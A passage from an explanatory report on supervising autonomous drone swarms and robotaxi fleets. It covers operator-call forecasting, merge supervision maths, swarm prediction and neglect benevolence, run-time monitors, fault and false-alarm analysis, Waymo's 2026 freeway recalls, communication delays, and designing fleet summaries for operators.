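| 2 | Random | 46 of 60 | 6.5 | £54.40 |
| 3 | Random | 49 of 60 | 6.7 | £55.47 |
| 3 | Model | 46 of 60 | 6.3 | £53.51 |

In the first experiment, the model's forecast raised the share of people who finished in time from 48% to 77%, with no increase in cost per delivery or workload. A random forecast raised the success rate just as much, probably because it always predicted failure once 160 seconds had passed. From then on, even its shortest forecast of 200 more seconds fell after the six-minute deadline. People responded by adding drones, which helped them finish in time but cost more.

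More accurate forecasts therefore mostly saved money in this task, and only about 4% per delivery when the researchers compared the two forecasts directly. Abioye and colleagues suggest that the task was simple enough for people to manage with a rough hint, and expect accuracy to matter more in complex missions. That is plausible, but they haven't tested it. The simulated drones never broke down or lost contact, and the screens with forecasts also showed what an extra drone would cost, which may have helped people regardless of the forecasts.

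The fake forecast is useful for testing such systems because, without it, the researchers could easily have credited the whole improvement to the model's accuracy. They also suggest displaying the software's confidence in each forecast, although *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) lists how to present such scores to swarm operators as an open question.

### Merging onto a highway

*Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (Hickert, Li and Wu, 2021) uses reachable sets to predict when an autonomous car needs a person. The cars in the study can drive themselves on a highway but may need help merging onto it. Software calls a remote operator only if the merging car and a vehicle on the highway could both reach the merge point within a set time. The operator then drives the car until the merge is complete. The researchers set the time at 5 to 8 seconds because people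 in an earlier study needed that long to take control of a vehicle safely.

The farthest a vehicle can travel in t seconds depends on its speed v and its maximum acceleration a:

distance = v × t + ½ × a × t²

Suppose a car on the highway is 100 metres from the merge point and travelling at 25 metres a second. The merging car is 60 metres away at 15 metres a second, and both can accelerate at 3 metres per second squared.

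1. The highway car could arrive when 25t + 1.5t² = 100, which is after 3.3 seconds.
2. The merging car could arrive when 15t + 1.5t² = 60, which is after 3.1 seconds.
3. Both could therefore be at the merge point within 3.3 seconds.

At their current speeds, both cars will arrive in exactly 4 seconds, so the danger in this case is real. Because this is less than 5 seconds, an operator should already be in control.

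To give the operator 8 seconds, the software has to call when the highway car is within 296 metres of the merge point and the merging car is within 216. Many of these calls will be unnecessary. If the cars kept their speeds from those distances, the highway car would be 64 metres past the merge point when the other one arrived. The formula also allows for the highway car reaching 49 metres a second (176 kilometres an hour). Assuming a lower top speed would prevent some unnecessary calls, but then one speeding driver could break the guarantee. The rule guarantees only that the software calls in time, and the operator can still be busy or make a mistake.

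#### How many operators the merges need

At a robotaxi support centre, a request can wait in a queue. A merging car can't wait, so Hickert and colleagues count a call as missed if no operator is free at that moment. If N is the number of operators and A is the average number that the calls would keep busy if none were missed, the share of missed calls is:

P(missed) = (A^N / N!) / S

S = the sum of A^k / k! for every k from 0 to N

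For example, 1,200 calls an hour that take 30 seconds each would keep 10 operators busy on average. The table compares this with half as many calls:

| Operators | Missed with 1,200 calls an hour | Missed with 600 calls an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 54 |
| 15 | 1 in 27 | 1 in 6,400 |
| 20 | 1 in 535 | 1 in 3.8 million |

Halving the number of calls cuts the share that a team of 15 operators misses from 1 in 27 to 1 in 6,400. The company would need 24 operators to match that by hiring alone, which is why the paper emphasizes preventing calls so strongly.

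#### Why cooperation helps

Cars can prevent calls in two ways. The first is to share their planned paths. The merging car then only has to allow for where an autonomous car on the highway will be in 8 seconds, plus a safety margin, instead of everywhere it might be, which in the example is a stretch of 296 metres.

Autonomous cars on the highway can also make room by slowing down to open a gap. The human drivers behind them then have to slow down too, so they can't reach the merge point either. Hickert and colleagues calculate the effect for a ring road on which each human driver could reach a tenth of the ring within the time allowed. Without cooperation, any given human driver has a 10% chance of triggering a call. With five cooperating cars at random places on the ring, the chance falls to 7.8%. If human drivers also tend to bunch up behind the cooperating cars, it falls to 5.2%, and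 with 15 cooperating cars, to 3.2%.

Across a network of such roads, when 30% of vehicles are autonomous, the operators cover 99.9999% of the calls if those vehicles cooperate and just over 90% if they don't. As autonomous cars become more common, operators have more merges to supervise if the cars can't communicate with each other. If the cars only share their paths, supervision is hardest when human and autonomous drivers are about equally common. With full cooperation, the company needs fewer operators overall as the share of autonomous cars grows.

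These percentages depend on cautious estimates of how often a merge needs an operator. The basic calculation adds up the stretch of the ring that each vehicle could reach, even where the stretches overlap. Ten stretches of a tenth of the ring each add up to 100%, but if the vehicles are placed at random, the chance that at least one can reach the merge point is 65%. Real teams might therefore miss fewer calls, and the gap between the two arrangements could differ from the published one.

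Hickert and colleagues also estimate how many cars one operator could handle without any of these methods, supervising every merge. They assume that a highway trip takes 18 minutes and includes one merge, which occupies the operator for a minute, so one operator could supervise 18 cars. Because only about a third of US driving is on such roads, they raise the upper limit for cars in general, to 52 in one part of the paper and 66 in another. None of these ratios is workable, because they require the merges to follow one another without gaps or overlaps. If the 18 cars merge at random times, the operator will already be busy when half of them need to merge.

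The study is a mathematical analysis, with no tests on people or in traffic. It assumes single-lane roads, vehicles spread evenly along them, and cars that reach the ramps independently of each other. The assumption of independent arrivals fails in the surges that cause support centres the most trouble. The study also assumes that cooperating cars control their own movements perfectly and that the drivers behind them brake safely.

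The takeover time is probably the weakest assumption for a real support centre. An operator who takes over a different car on a different ramp every minute may need more than 8 seconds to understand each scene. If they need 12 seconds, the stretch of road that the highway car could reach grows from 296 to 516 metres. The software then has to call operators far more often, so slower operators would also have more calls to handle.

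### How well people forecast swarms

Operators also forecast a swarm's behaviour by watching it, and they are surprisingly good at recognising what it is doing. Walker (2017), in *Improving Operator Recognition and Prediction of Emergent Swarm Behaviors*, showed 72 people short videos of 2,048 simulated robots. The robots followed a rule that made them gather at a point, move off together or spread out, but some ignored it and moved at random. Walker increased the share of random robots each time a person recognised the behaviour. On average, people could still recognise it when 85% of the robots moved at random, which left about 300 following the rule. Several said they unfocused their eyes and looked for a pattern in the whole group.

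Gathering was the easiest behaviour to recognise. Watching for longer helped people recognise a group moving off together, because the robots needed time to settle on a common direction. People did worst when all the robots moved at random, often seeing a behaviour where there was none. An operator who has just given an order may therefore think the swarm is obeying when it isn't.

In a second experiment, 26 people watched 256 robots and drew on a touch screen where they expected the swarm to be at the end of a 30-second trial. Walker, Lewis and Sycara (2016), in *The Effect of Display Type on Operator Prediction of Future Swarm States*, report that people forecast as accurately when they saw only the swarm's average position and an ellipse around it as when they saw every robot. Their forecasts were worse when they saw only a few selected robots. People evidently predict a swarm's movement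 from its overall position and shape. The experiment did not test whether they could predict what a single robot would do, and an ellipse would be little help with that.

People also make systematic errors. In *Human perception and prediction of robot swarm motion*, participants watched groups of triangles and predicted where the centre of the group would be. Their predictions depended on how the group moved and on the rule that linked its members. The same researchers had earlier found that people misjudge the centre of even a stationary group, and that the error depends on where the group seems to be heading.

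People can get better at predicting a swarm's behavior with practice. Walker describes an earlier study in which people chose whether a swarm should gather or spread out to cover as much as possible of an area with obstacles. Over 50 trials, they improved from 60% correct to 80%, where guessing would give 50%. This is encouraging for training, but an operator who is wrong one time in five still needs a way to correct the order.

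### When it pays to wait

A swarm going the wrong way sometimes does better if the operator resists the natural urge to correct it at once. Researchers call this neglect benevolence. The fan-out formula assumes the opposite, that a vehicle does worse the longer the operator leaves it alone.

Waiting can help because a swarm needs time to settle after each command. Suppose an operator orders three robots to head east, at 90 degrees on the compass. Because of errors in their sensors, they set off at 70, 90 and 140 degrees. Every two seconds, each robot changes its heading to the average of its own and its neighbours', and the middle robot is the only one that can sense both of the others:

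| Time | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70° | 90° | 140° |
| 2 seconds | 80° | 100° | 115° |
| 4 seconds | 90° | 98° | 108° |
| 6 seconds | 94° | 99° | 103° |

After six seconds the robots are nearly parallel but heading about nine degrees too far south. If the operator notices this after two seconds and sends a new heading, each robot makes a new error and the process starts again. An operator who keeps correcting the swarm may never let it settle, and the robots drift apart.

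In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) asked 21 people to guide 40 simulated robots around a field with 40 hidden targets. A target counted as found only if at least six robots detected it at once, so the swarm had to stay together. In one condition, commands took 10 seconds to reach the robots, and updates from the robots took another 10 to come back. Another condition had the same delays, but the display also showed each robot's predicted position at the time a new command would take effect.

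| Average result | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |
| Heading commands | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectedness of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

The delay made operators give fewer commands, which kept the swarm better connected. They still found fewer targets because they were steering with outdated information. The prediction recovered most of this loss, even though it only extended each robot's current course in a straight line. So a simple forecast can help when delay is the main problem.

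The experiment supports neglect benevolence only indirectly. It shows that a swarm holds together better with fewer commands, but not that people found more targets by waiting. Participants could also command the robots into formation. Some did so early, which kept the swarm together but made its heading less accurate, while others waited for the headings to settle. Both groups found about the same number of targets.

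The mathematical case is firmer. *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) proved that waiting before giving a new command can help in a class of linear systems in which, roughly speaking, robots move faster the farther they are from their goal. For example, suppose a swarm is heading for a point 100 metres away and covers a tenth of the remaining distance every second, but the operator now wants it to stop at 50 metres. If the operator changes the goal immediately, the swarm slows down early and takes 38 seconds to get within a metre of the new goal. If the operator waits 7 seconds, the swarm approaches the 50-metre mark faster and gets within a metre of it after 15 seconds in total. Waiting would have no advantage if the swarm moved at a constant speed.

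Nagavalli and colleagues also provide an algorithm that calculates the best moment for a new command. *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Thome, 2014), a student project with the same research group, demonstrated the effect with several small wheeled robots. In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) asked people to choose when to switch a swarm from one formation to another. Participants learned to choose times close to the best moment, and did better with a display that made it easier to see how close the robots were to agreement.

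When a swarm is too complicated for an exact calculation, *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) suggests judging its readiness for a new command by the time since the last one, how accurately it is following its heading and how well it is holding together. Such advice should apply only to routine commands. If a swarm is flying towards a crowd, the operator should stop it immediately, even if that leaves the formation in disorder.

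### Limiting behaviour to make it predictable

A city can also make its drones easier to predict by restricting what they may do. If it lowers the top speed from 15 to 10 metres a second, the area a drone could reach in 10 seconds shrinks by more than half, but a 3-kilometre flight takes 300 seconds instead of 200. Cooperation between merging cars also causes delays, because every car that slows down to make room holds up the traffic behind it. Hickert and colleagues leave the effect on traffic for future work, so it is unclear how much using fewer operators would delay other drivers.

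An operator can make a swarm more predictable by controlling it more tightly, but the swarm then also follows the operator's mistakes. Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall (2019), in *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems*, simulated a swarm modelled on honeybees choosing a nest. The robots explored, reported the sites they found and recruited others to inspect the best ones, until the group agreed on a site. An operator could influence the robots by placing beacons on a map. Weak beacons attracted most of the exploring robots that came near. Strong beacons also drew robots from the base and made them ignore sites elsewhere.

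A stubborn operator with strong beacons could make the swarm choose any site, however bad. With weak beacons, the swarm chose the best site more often despite the operator's bad advice. The researchers then surrounded the best site with traps that the operator didn't know about. Strong beacons led at least 80% of the robots into the traps, while weak ones never led in more than 21%.

The researchers simulated the operator in these tests, and a real person might have stopped after the first losses. Leaving the swarm alone is also risky, because it often chose badly without help. With 50 robots, it found the best of 6 possible sites 65% of the time, and the best of 48 only 39% of the time. An operator with good information could improve on that. How much control the operator should have therefore depends on whether they or the robots have better information about the place, which can change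 during a mission.

In war, an enemy can also exploit predictable behaviour. If supply drones always take the shortest of ten possible routes, the enemy has to watch only that one. If software chooses among the ten at random, an enemy watching one route meets only a tenth of the flights. Random choice makes the flights longer, by 20% if the shortest route takes 10 minutes and the ten average 12. The operator can still know each route in advance if the software reports its choice, but the enemy must not be able to read those reports. In civilian traffic too, other drivers may push in more often once they learn that autonomous cars always make room.

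The earthquake drones have no enemy who could exploit predictable behavior, so the city can make the important parts of their behavior predictable. It could forbid flights over crowds, limit speed near people and otherwise let the drones choose their own routes. The operator wouldn't know exactly where each drone will be in a minute, but would know which places all 100 will avoid. This requires limits that the drones' software can't break to finish an inspection faster.

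## Monitoring vehicles and detecting faults across the fleet

Limits on what the drones may do protect people only if the drones stay within them. A drone can break a limit because of a software error, a worn motor or a false position reading, so software has to check the drones continuously and alert the operator when it finds a problem.

### What to monitor

Most monitoring relies on six kinds of information, all of which can mislead:

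| Information | Fault it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The drone has left its street | The position reading may itself be wrong |
| Energy | Too little charge to fly home | An old battery can lose its last 20% quickly |
| Sensors | A camera has stopped sending pictures | A dirty camera still sends pictures |
| Communications | The drone has lost contact | It may only be behind a building |
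| Task progress | An inspection has stalled | Blurred pictures may count as a finished wall |
| The drone's own confidence | It is unsure whether a gap is wide enough | It may be confident and wrong |

Readings are often more informative in combination. The monitoring software in *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) records each robot's forward speed, turning speed and power consumption six times a second, in five-second windows. A robot with dust in its wheels might still reach its normal speed but use more power to do so, and detecting this requires both readings.

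The city has to compare a vehicle's reported confidence with the results to find out whether that confidence is accurate. Suppose the drones judge 1,000 gaps to be wide enough, each with 99% confidence. About 10 of those gaps should turn out to be too narrow. If 80 do, the drones are overconfident, because they are right only 92% of the time. The city needs to check a random sample of confident decisions, because drones don't request help with these and operators may never see the mistakes. It also has to repeat the check when conditions change, since confidence that is accurate in clear air may be far too high in smoke.

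### Run-time monitors

A run-time monitor needs a rule that is precise enough for software to check. For example, the city might want its drones to stay at least 10 metres apart, but allow for gusts that briefly push two of them together. In words, the rule is that whenever two drones are less than 10 metres apart, they must be at least 10 metres apart again within 3 seconds. In temporal logic, with d for the distance in metres, it is:

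G (d < 10 → F[0,3] (d ≥ 10))

G means "at all times", the arrow means "if this, then that", and F[0,3] means "at some moment in the next 3 seconds". Suppose the monitor measures the distance between the drones once a second and gets 12, 9, 8, 9 and 11 metres. The drones came too close at the second measurement and were far enough apart again three seconds later, so they followed the rule. If the last measurement had been 9 metres, the monitor would have raised an alarm.

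This rule has two gaps. The monitor can't report a violation until the 3 seconds are over, by which time the drones may have collided. The city should therefore add a rule with no grace period, such as G (d ≥ 5), so that the operator hears of a near miss at once. The rule also permits a pair of drones to come too close for two seconds out of every four, all day long. Requiring them to separate within 3 seconds and then stay apart for 10 would close that gap:

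G (d < 10 → F[0,3] G[0,10] (d ≥ 10))

A fleet of 1,000 drones has 499,500 pairs, but the monitor can skip most of them. If no drone flies faster than 15 metres a second, two drones can approach each other at no more than 30 metres a second. A pair more than 100 metres apart therefore can't come within 10 metres of each other in the next 3 seconds.

Researchers have written similar rules for communication. In *Monitoring Spatially Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems with Alternating Finite Automata* (2025), a simulated drone that loses contact with the rest of its swarm has one second to reconnect to another drone or a ground station through at most two radio links. *STL-GO* (2025) monitors simulated surveillance drones that must stay at least 0.3 miles (about 480 metres) apart and must each be able to sense and communicate with another drone at some point within two minutes. Software can detect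 a breach of the distance rule immediately, but it needs the full two minutes to establish that a drone has failed to make contact, so the time limit in such a rule also determines how late the operator learns of a problem.

A monitor can only check what the sensors measure. If a faulty satellite signal shifts every drone's reported position 5 metres east, the calculated distances between drones are still right, so the monitor raises no alarm even though the whole fleet is flying 5 metres closer to the buildings on one side of the street.

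### Comparing vehicles with each other

Rules for every fault are hard to write in advance because normal behaviour depends on the task and the weather. A drone that uses 240 watts to hover may have a worn motor or may be working against wind. If 29 other drones nearby are using 200 watts each, wear is more likely. Comparing vehicles in this way gives the software an up-to-date standard of normal behaviour without anyone having to program it.

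Robots can make this comparison by exchanging data or by watching each other. In *Bugs with Features* (2025), a robot uses its camera to estimate how its neighbours are moving and can treat one that moves too slowly as faulty. This works even if the faulty robot can't report its own condition. The paper concentrates on one of the most severe failures in a swarm, in which a robot stops permanently but its neighbours still treat it as healthy. If they are trying to stay close to it, that one robot can hold back the group. Judging by speed can also mistake a healthy robot for a faulty one when it has stopped for a good reason, such as to let another pass.

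Faults that come and go are harder to catch. *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (2025) gives each robot backup sources for the data it normally receives from particular other robots. The check has four steps:

1. The robot collects a set of readings from its usual source and from the backups.
2. For each backup path, it calculates how much better a fault would explain the readings than normal operation would.
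3. It compares this score with a threshold based on the median and spread of the recent scores, which a few extreme values hardly change.
4. It decides whether there is a fault from the number of backup paths whose scores exceed the threshold.

For example, if a robot's usual source puts a landmark 12 metres away and three backups put it at about 10, the usual source is probably at fault. If only one backup disagrees with the usual source, that backup may be at fault. The method requires extra communication, and it can't detect the fault if the usual source and the backups get their data from the same faulty sensor.

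Gradual wear poses a different problem because there is no clear moment when a robot becomes faulty. *Detecting and Diagnosing Faults in Autonomous Robot Swarms* (O'Keeffe, 2024) describes a method modelled on the immune system. The software turns short records of each robot's behaviour into artificial "antibodies" and scores them by how they match other records. A score above a set level counts as a fault. O'Keeffe tested the method on swarms of up to 20 simulated robots whose motors and sensors wore out at different rates while they gathered objects. The aim was to flag a robot early enough for it to reach a maintenance area by itself, but not so early that it wasted time there. Swarms using the method averaged between 70% and 97% of the performance they achieved in perfect conditions, and in most of the cases tested no robot failed in the field.

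These results are encouraging, but a city would also need to know how many alarms the method produces. O'Keeffe measures false alarms as the share of a healthy robot's time during which the software wrongly considers it faulty. If that share were 1% in a fleet of 1,000 healthy drones, the software would wrongly consider an average of 10 drones faulty at any moment. That could mean 10 new alarms an hour if each lasted an hour, or 600 if each lasted a minute. The false alarm rate is therefore of little use for planning an operator's work without the length of each alarm or the number of checks.

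### Situations unlike the training data

A vehicle whose hardware works perfectly can still fail because its software was never trained to handle the situation. If the earthquake drones learned to recognise buildings from pictures of intact streets, they may fail to recognise a leaning tower.

One way to detect such cases is to train software on examples of abnormal behaviour. *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (2025) describes an earlier detector of this kind, a neural network that classified robots' movements as normal or anomalous from errors in their position and formation. Its developers created the anomalous examples by disturbing the robots' controls. The drawback is that the network learns only the kinds of disturbance they thought of, and an earthquake produces others. *Discovering Antagonists* raises a similar objection to another system, which needs known signatures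 of abnormal behaviour. The paper is about robots that work against the rest of their swarm, and an adversary has reason to avoid known signatures.

Alternatively, software can learn only what is normal and flag whatever is too different. It can reduce each camera picture to a list of numbers, then measure how far that list is from the nearest one in the training data. If the city sets the threshold so that 1% of ordinary pictures exceed it, and each drone checks one picture a second, 100 drones produce 3,600 false flags an hour. The software would therefore have to wait for several unusual pictures in a row before alerting an operator.

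How unusual a scene looks also doesn't show how dangerous it is. A street full of carnival balloons may be very unlike anything in the training data but easy to fly over. A cracked balcony can look much like the thousands of sound ones in the training pictures, so no measure of unfamiliarity will detect it.

### Why most alarms can be false

False alarms are an even bigger problem in detecting faults than in forecasting which drones will need help, because faults are much rarer. Suppose software checks each of 1,000 vehicles once a minute and wrongly raises an alarm in 0.1% of the checks. If two real faults occur each hour and the software catches 95% of them, operators will get about 60 false alarms an hour and only about two real ones.

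- Checks: 1,000 × 60 = 60,000 an hour
- False alarms: 60,000 × 0.001 = 60 an hour
- Real faults caught: 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 an hour
- Share of alarms that are real: 1.9 / 61.9 = about 3%

Operators therefore see about 62 alarms an hour and find a real fault behind one in 33. If each alarm takes a minute to check, the alarms occupy slightly more than one person's whole working time. Catching every fault would barely help, because the real share would still be only 3.2%. The false alarm rate matters far more:

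| False alarms per check | Alarms an hour | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 62 | 3% |
| 0.01% | 7.9 | 24% |
| 0.003% | 3.7 | 51% |
| 0.001% | 2.5 | 76% |

For half of the alarms to be real, the software can raise a false alarm in only about one check in 32,000. The table is based on software that still catches 95% of the faults. This is difficult to achieve because the usual ways of reducing false alarms also make the software miss faults or report them later.

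#### Raising the threshold

Suppose the software monitors motor temperature. In a healthy drone, the reading varies around its expected value with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. Faulty motors run 9.5 degrees too hot on average, with the same spread because some faults are milder than others. An alarm set at 6.2 degrees above the expected value gives the rates in the example, 0.1% false alarms and 95% of faults caught. Raising the threshold to 8 degrees cuts the false alarm rate to about 0.003%, but the software then catches only 77% of faults. It misses 11 faults a day instead of two or three, and the missed faults are the mild ones that a mechanic could have fixed most easily.

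#### Waiting for confirmation

The software could instead raise an alarm only when two checks in a row indicate a fault. If false alarms were independent, this would cut them from 60 an hour to one every 17 hours. But the cause of a false alarm, such as glare or a strong wind, often lasts longer than a minute. If half of the false alarms recur at the next check, 30 an hour remain.

The extra minute can also be a problem, since a drone flying at 15 metres a second travels 900 metres in that time. A fault that appears at every other check never triggers an alarm. A sensible compromise is to wait for confirmation when a motor is 7 degrees too hot but raise the alarm immediately at 15 degrees.

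#### Grouping alarms

Grouping alarms reduces the number of messages without changing what the software detects. If 40 of the 62 alarms come from drones that lose their satellite signal beside the same tower, the operator can get one message about the tower, reducing the total to 23. The group may hide a drone whose receiver is broken, but the software can find it by checking whether each alarm clears after the drone moves away from the tower. Grouping makes it easier to see that many vehicles have the same problem, but operators still need to know which of the remaining messages to deal with first.

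### When the whole fleet shares a fault

Comparing vehicles works only while most of them are healthy. Suppose a dust cloud clogs the motors of some of the 30 drones in the earlier example, so that they need 240 watts to hover instead of 200. If five are clogged, they stand out from the rest. If 20 are clogged, the typical drone uses 240 watts, and the ten healthy ones look abnormal. If all 30 are clogged, none stands out.

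O'Keeffe points out that methods based on comparison can't easily detect faults that affect most of the robots, and that wear makes this worse. If the software leaves worn robots in service, its standard of normal behaviour declines, which makes the next worn robot harder to detect. He suggests combining comparison with a fixed model of how a healthy robot should behave. The model could show that 240 watts is too much for a drone in still air, even if many others use the same amount. To detect a shared positioning error, the drones need an outside reference, such as a landmark whose true location the city knows.

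Software faults are the clearest case, because every vehicle with the same version has the same fault from the moment it is installed. Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes in 2026 shows how hard such a fault can be to eliminate:

| Date | What happened | What Waymo did |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six entries into construction zones in Phoenix, past signs closing the ramps | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of closures |
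| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again, updated the software and resumed on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents in closed lanes | Changed the software on 6 November to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed | Suspended driverless freeway rides |

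The spring incidents are described in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator. Waymo said the software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. It reported that all 3,871 recalled vehicles have the defect. At most 13 cars were involved in the incidents listed in the filing, so more than 3,800 others had the same fault but did not show it on those days. An inspection comparing the 13 with the rest would have found nothing unusual about them.

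The autumn incidents began after every driverless car had received the update. The Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. Waymo changed its software that day, but the three entries on 9 November still happened, according to the later recall notice cited in Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026).

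On 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo also suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets. Its cars continued to operate on ordinary streets. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo planned to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. The recall that followed covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire fleet. Waymo was still working on a permanent fix on 30 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of the autumn lane closures.

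A car that doesn't recognise a road closure won't request help with it, so operators may not find out until the car is among the construction workers. They need a source of information other than the car. For planned roadworks, software can compare each car's position with the road authority's list of closures. Waymo's changes in June included better ways to identify planned construction zones and more options for remote assistance once a car had entered one. But the road authority's list doesn't include a roadblock the police set up a minute ago, and an out-of-date list may be worse than none if operators rely on it.

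The company can also look for repeated incidents. If a fleet averaged one wrong entry a month and the entries were independent, two would fall on the same day only about once in five years. Two in one day therefore strongly suggest a common cause, and a company could decide in advance to take the whole fleet off freeways when that happens. The filing doesn't give the times of the seven entries on 18 May, but unless they were almost simultaneous, such a rule could have prevented some of them.

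A single incident can reveal a fault shared by a whole fleet. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road that it couldn't cross. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* shows that Waymo changed its operations the same day and that the recall covered a defect in both generations of its driving software. This is the right way to treat a software fault, because repairing or withdrawing only the car that revealed it would leave the same fault in the rest of the fleet.

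Installing updates in stages lets operators compare cars running the new software with cars running the old. If 100 of 1,000 cars get the new version and have five incidents in a week, while the other 900 have none, operators have strong reason to suspect the update. Staging also limits the damage a faulty update can do, but it delays fixes for the cars updated last, which is a serious drawback when the old version is dangerous.

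### Old data and silence

All of these checks depend on data that are already slightly old when they arrive. When the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how long a message takes to travel between a vehicle and an operator, the averages ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds one way:

| Company | Average one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
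| Waymo, operators in the US | 150 ms | Not published |
| Waymo, operators overseas | 250 ms | Not published |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not published |
| Motional | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms to it | Not published |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 ms |

Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. The omission is more serious for Tesla, whose operators can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour. The senator's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but notes that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance.

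In remote assistance, the operator's thinking time usually adds more delay than the connection. If an overseas Waymo operator takes 10 seconds to answer a question, the answer reaches the car 10.5 seconds after the car recorded the scene, assuming the same delay in both directions. For an operator in the US, the total is 10.3 seconds. A pedestrian could walk about 15 metres in either time.

Long interruptions are a greater danger, but they can be hard to detect from an average. If 99% of messages take 150 milliseconds and 1% take 5 seconds, the average is only about 200 milliseconds. Companies should also report how often the delay exceeds a stated limit, such as one second.

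The vehicle can reject outdated advice. Zoox told the senator that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality or creates a safety risk, even if the operator's picture was out of date. This helps only if the car can interpret the scene well enough to detect the conflict, and it may have requested help because it couldn't. It is also useful to add a time limit, so that each answer includes the time of the picture the operator used and the car repeats its request if that picture is more than, say, 15 seconds old.

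Operators also need to see how old their data are. Each vehicle should timestamp a reading when it takes it, because a message that has just arrived may have spent 20 seconds in a queue. The screen can then display the age of the data and fade the vehicle's symbol as they get older. It can also replace the symbol with the vehicle's reachable set, the area the vehicle could have reached since the reading. For a drone with a top speed of 15 metres a second in still air, this is a circle with a radius of 30 metres after 2 seconds and 300 metres after 20. Video needs a visible clock, because a frozen picture of an empty street looks the same as a live one.

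If no data arrive, the vehicle may have crashed, or it may be behind a building. A common way to detect lost contact is to have each vehicle send a short "heartbeat" message every second, even when it has nothing to report. With 1,000 vehicles and 1% of messages lost at random, an alarm for every missing heartbeat would sound 36,000 times an hour. Waiting for three missing heartbeats in a row reduces this to about four an hour, and waiting for four reduces it to less than one a day. Real losses cluster, for instance when a drone flies behind a tower, so alarms that wait for three or four would sound more often than this. By the fourth missing heartbeat, a drone could be 60 metres from its last known position.

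Several companies told the senator that their cars are often designed to enter a minimal risk condition if they can't reach an operator in time. A network failure can therefore stop many cars at once, as reportedly happened in Wuhan. The monitoring software should report how many vehicles have lost contact at the same time and where, since 50 cars that lose contact in one district probably share a network problem.

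The monitor can also fail, and an operator who relies on alerts may assume that no alarms means no faults. The monitor should send a regular heartbeat, but a program can keep sending heartbeats after it has stopped checking anything. A better test is to feed it simulated faults at random times, such as a fictitious drone flying too close to another, and warn the operator if no alarm follows.

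## Summarising fleet data for the operator

Monitoring software can alert an operator to a problem, but the operator also needs to know how the whole job is going. The 100 drones over the earthquake city transmit 2,000 readings a second, so the operator has to rely on a summary, and whoever designs it decides which information to leave out.

### What makes a summary good

A good summary lets an operator decide as well as they would with the full data, but faster. Suppose the city tests this by showing operators 50 moments from recorded flights and asking which drones they would recall. With the full data and unlimited time, they choose correctly 48 times and take four minutes on average. With one summary they get 47 right and take 15 seconds, and with a shorter one they get 40 right and take 5 seconds. The first summary is clearly worth having. The shorter one saves another 10 seconds but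 causes seven more mistakes. A mistake may only waste a flight, if the operator recalls a healthy drone, but it could injure someone if the operator leaves a drone in the air with an empty battery.

The result applies only to the decision tested. A count of finished buildings may be all an operator needs to decide whether to request more drones before dark, but it doesn't help them choose which drones to recall.

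### Why averages hide trouble

Suppose 97 drones have 64% of their battery charge left and three have 8%. The average is:

(97 × 64 + 3 × 8) / 100 = 62.3%

An operator who sees an average of 62% has no reason to act, although three drones are about to crash. The median, 64%, is even more reassuring. The standard deviation, 9.6 points, doesn't help much either, because it would be about the same if the drones were spread evenly between 46% and 79% and none was in trouble. When the three drones crash and stop transmitting, the average rises to 64%.

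A better summary combines four kinds of information:

- **Counts:** 97 drones have enough charge to get home and 3 don't.
- **Extremes:** The lowest charge is 8%.
- **Exceptions:** The three are drones 12, 41 and 77, all near the river.
- **Trends:** Each drone uses 2 percentage points a minute, so these three have four minutes left.

The trend also shows a problem with the other 97 that a snapshot of their healthy batteries would not. If drones have to head home at 14%, all 97 will turn back 25 minutes from now. A landing area that can take 10 drones a minute would need almost 10 minutes to land them all, but at 14% they can stay in the air for only 7. The operator should therefore start recalling some of them early.

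A count depends on the threshold the designer chooses. A count of drones below 10% charge leaves out one at 11%. Charge alone is also a poor measure, because it doesn't account for the flight back. A drone with 12% left is safe if it is directly above the landing area, but one with 30% left that is 15 kilometres away needs 33% to get back at 15 metres a second. The software should work out how much charge each drone will have when it lands, and count the drones that will have too little.

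The counts should also add up to the whole fleet. If six of 100 drones have sent no data for a minute, an operator who sees "94 healthy, 0 faulty" may not notice that six are missing. The summary needs a third count for drones whose condition is unknown.

### CCAST's displays

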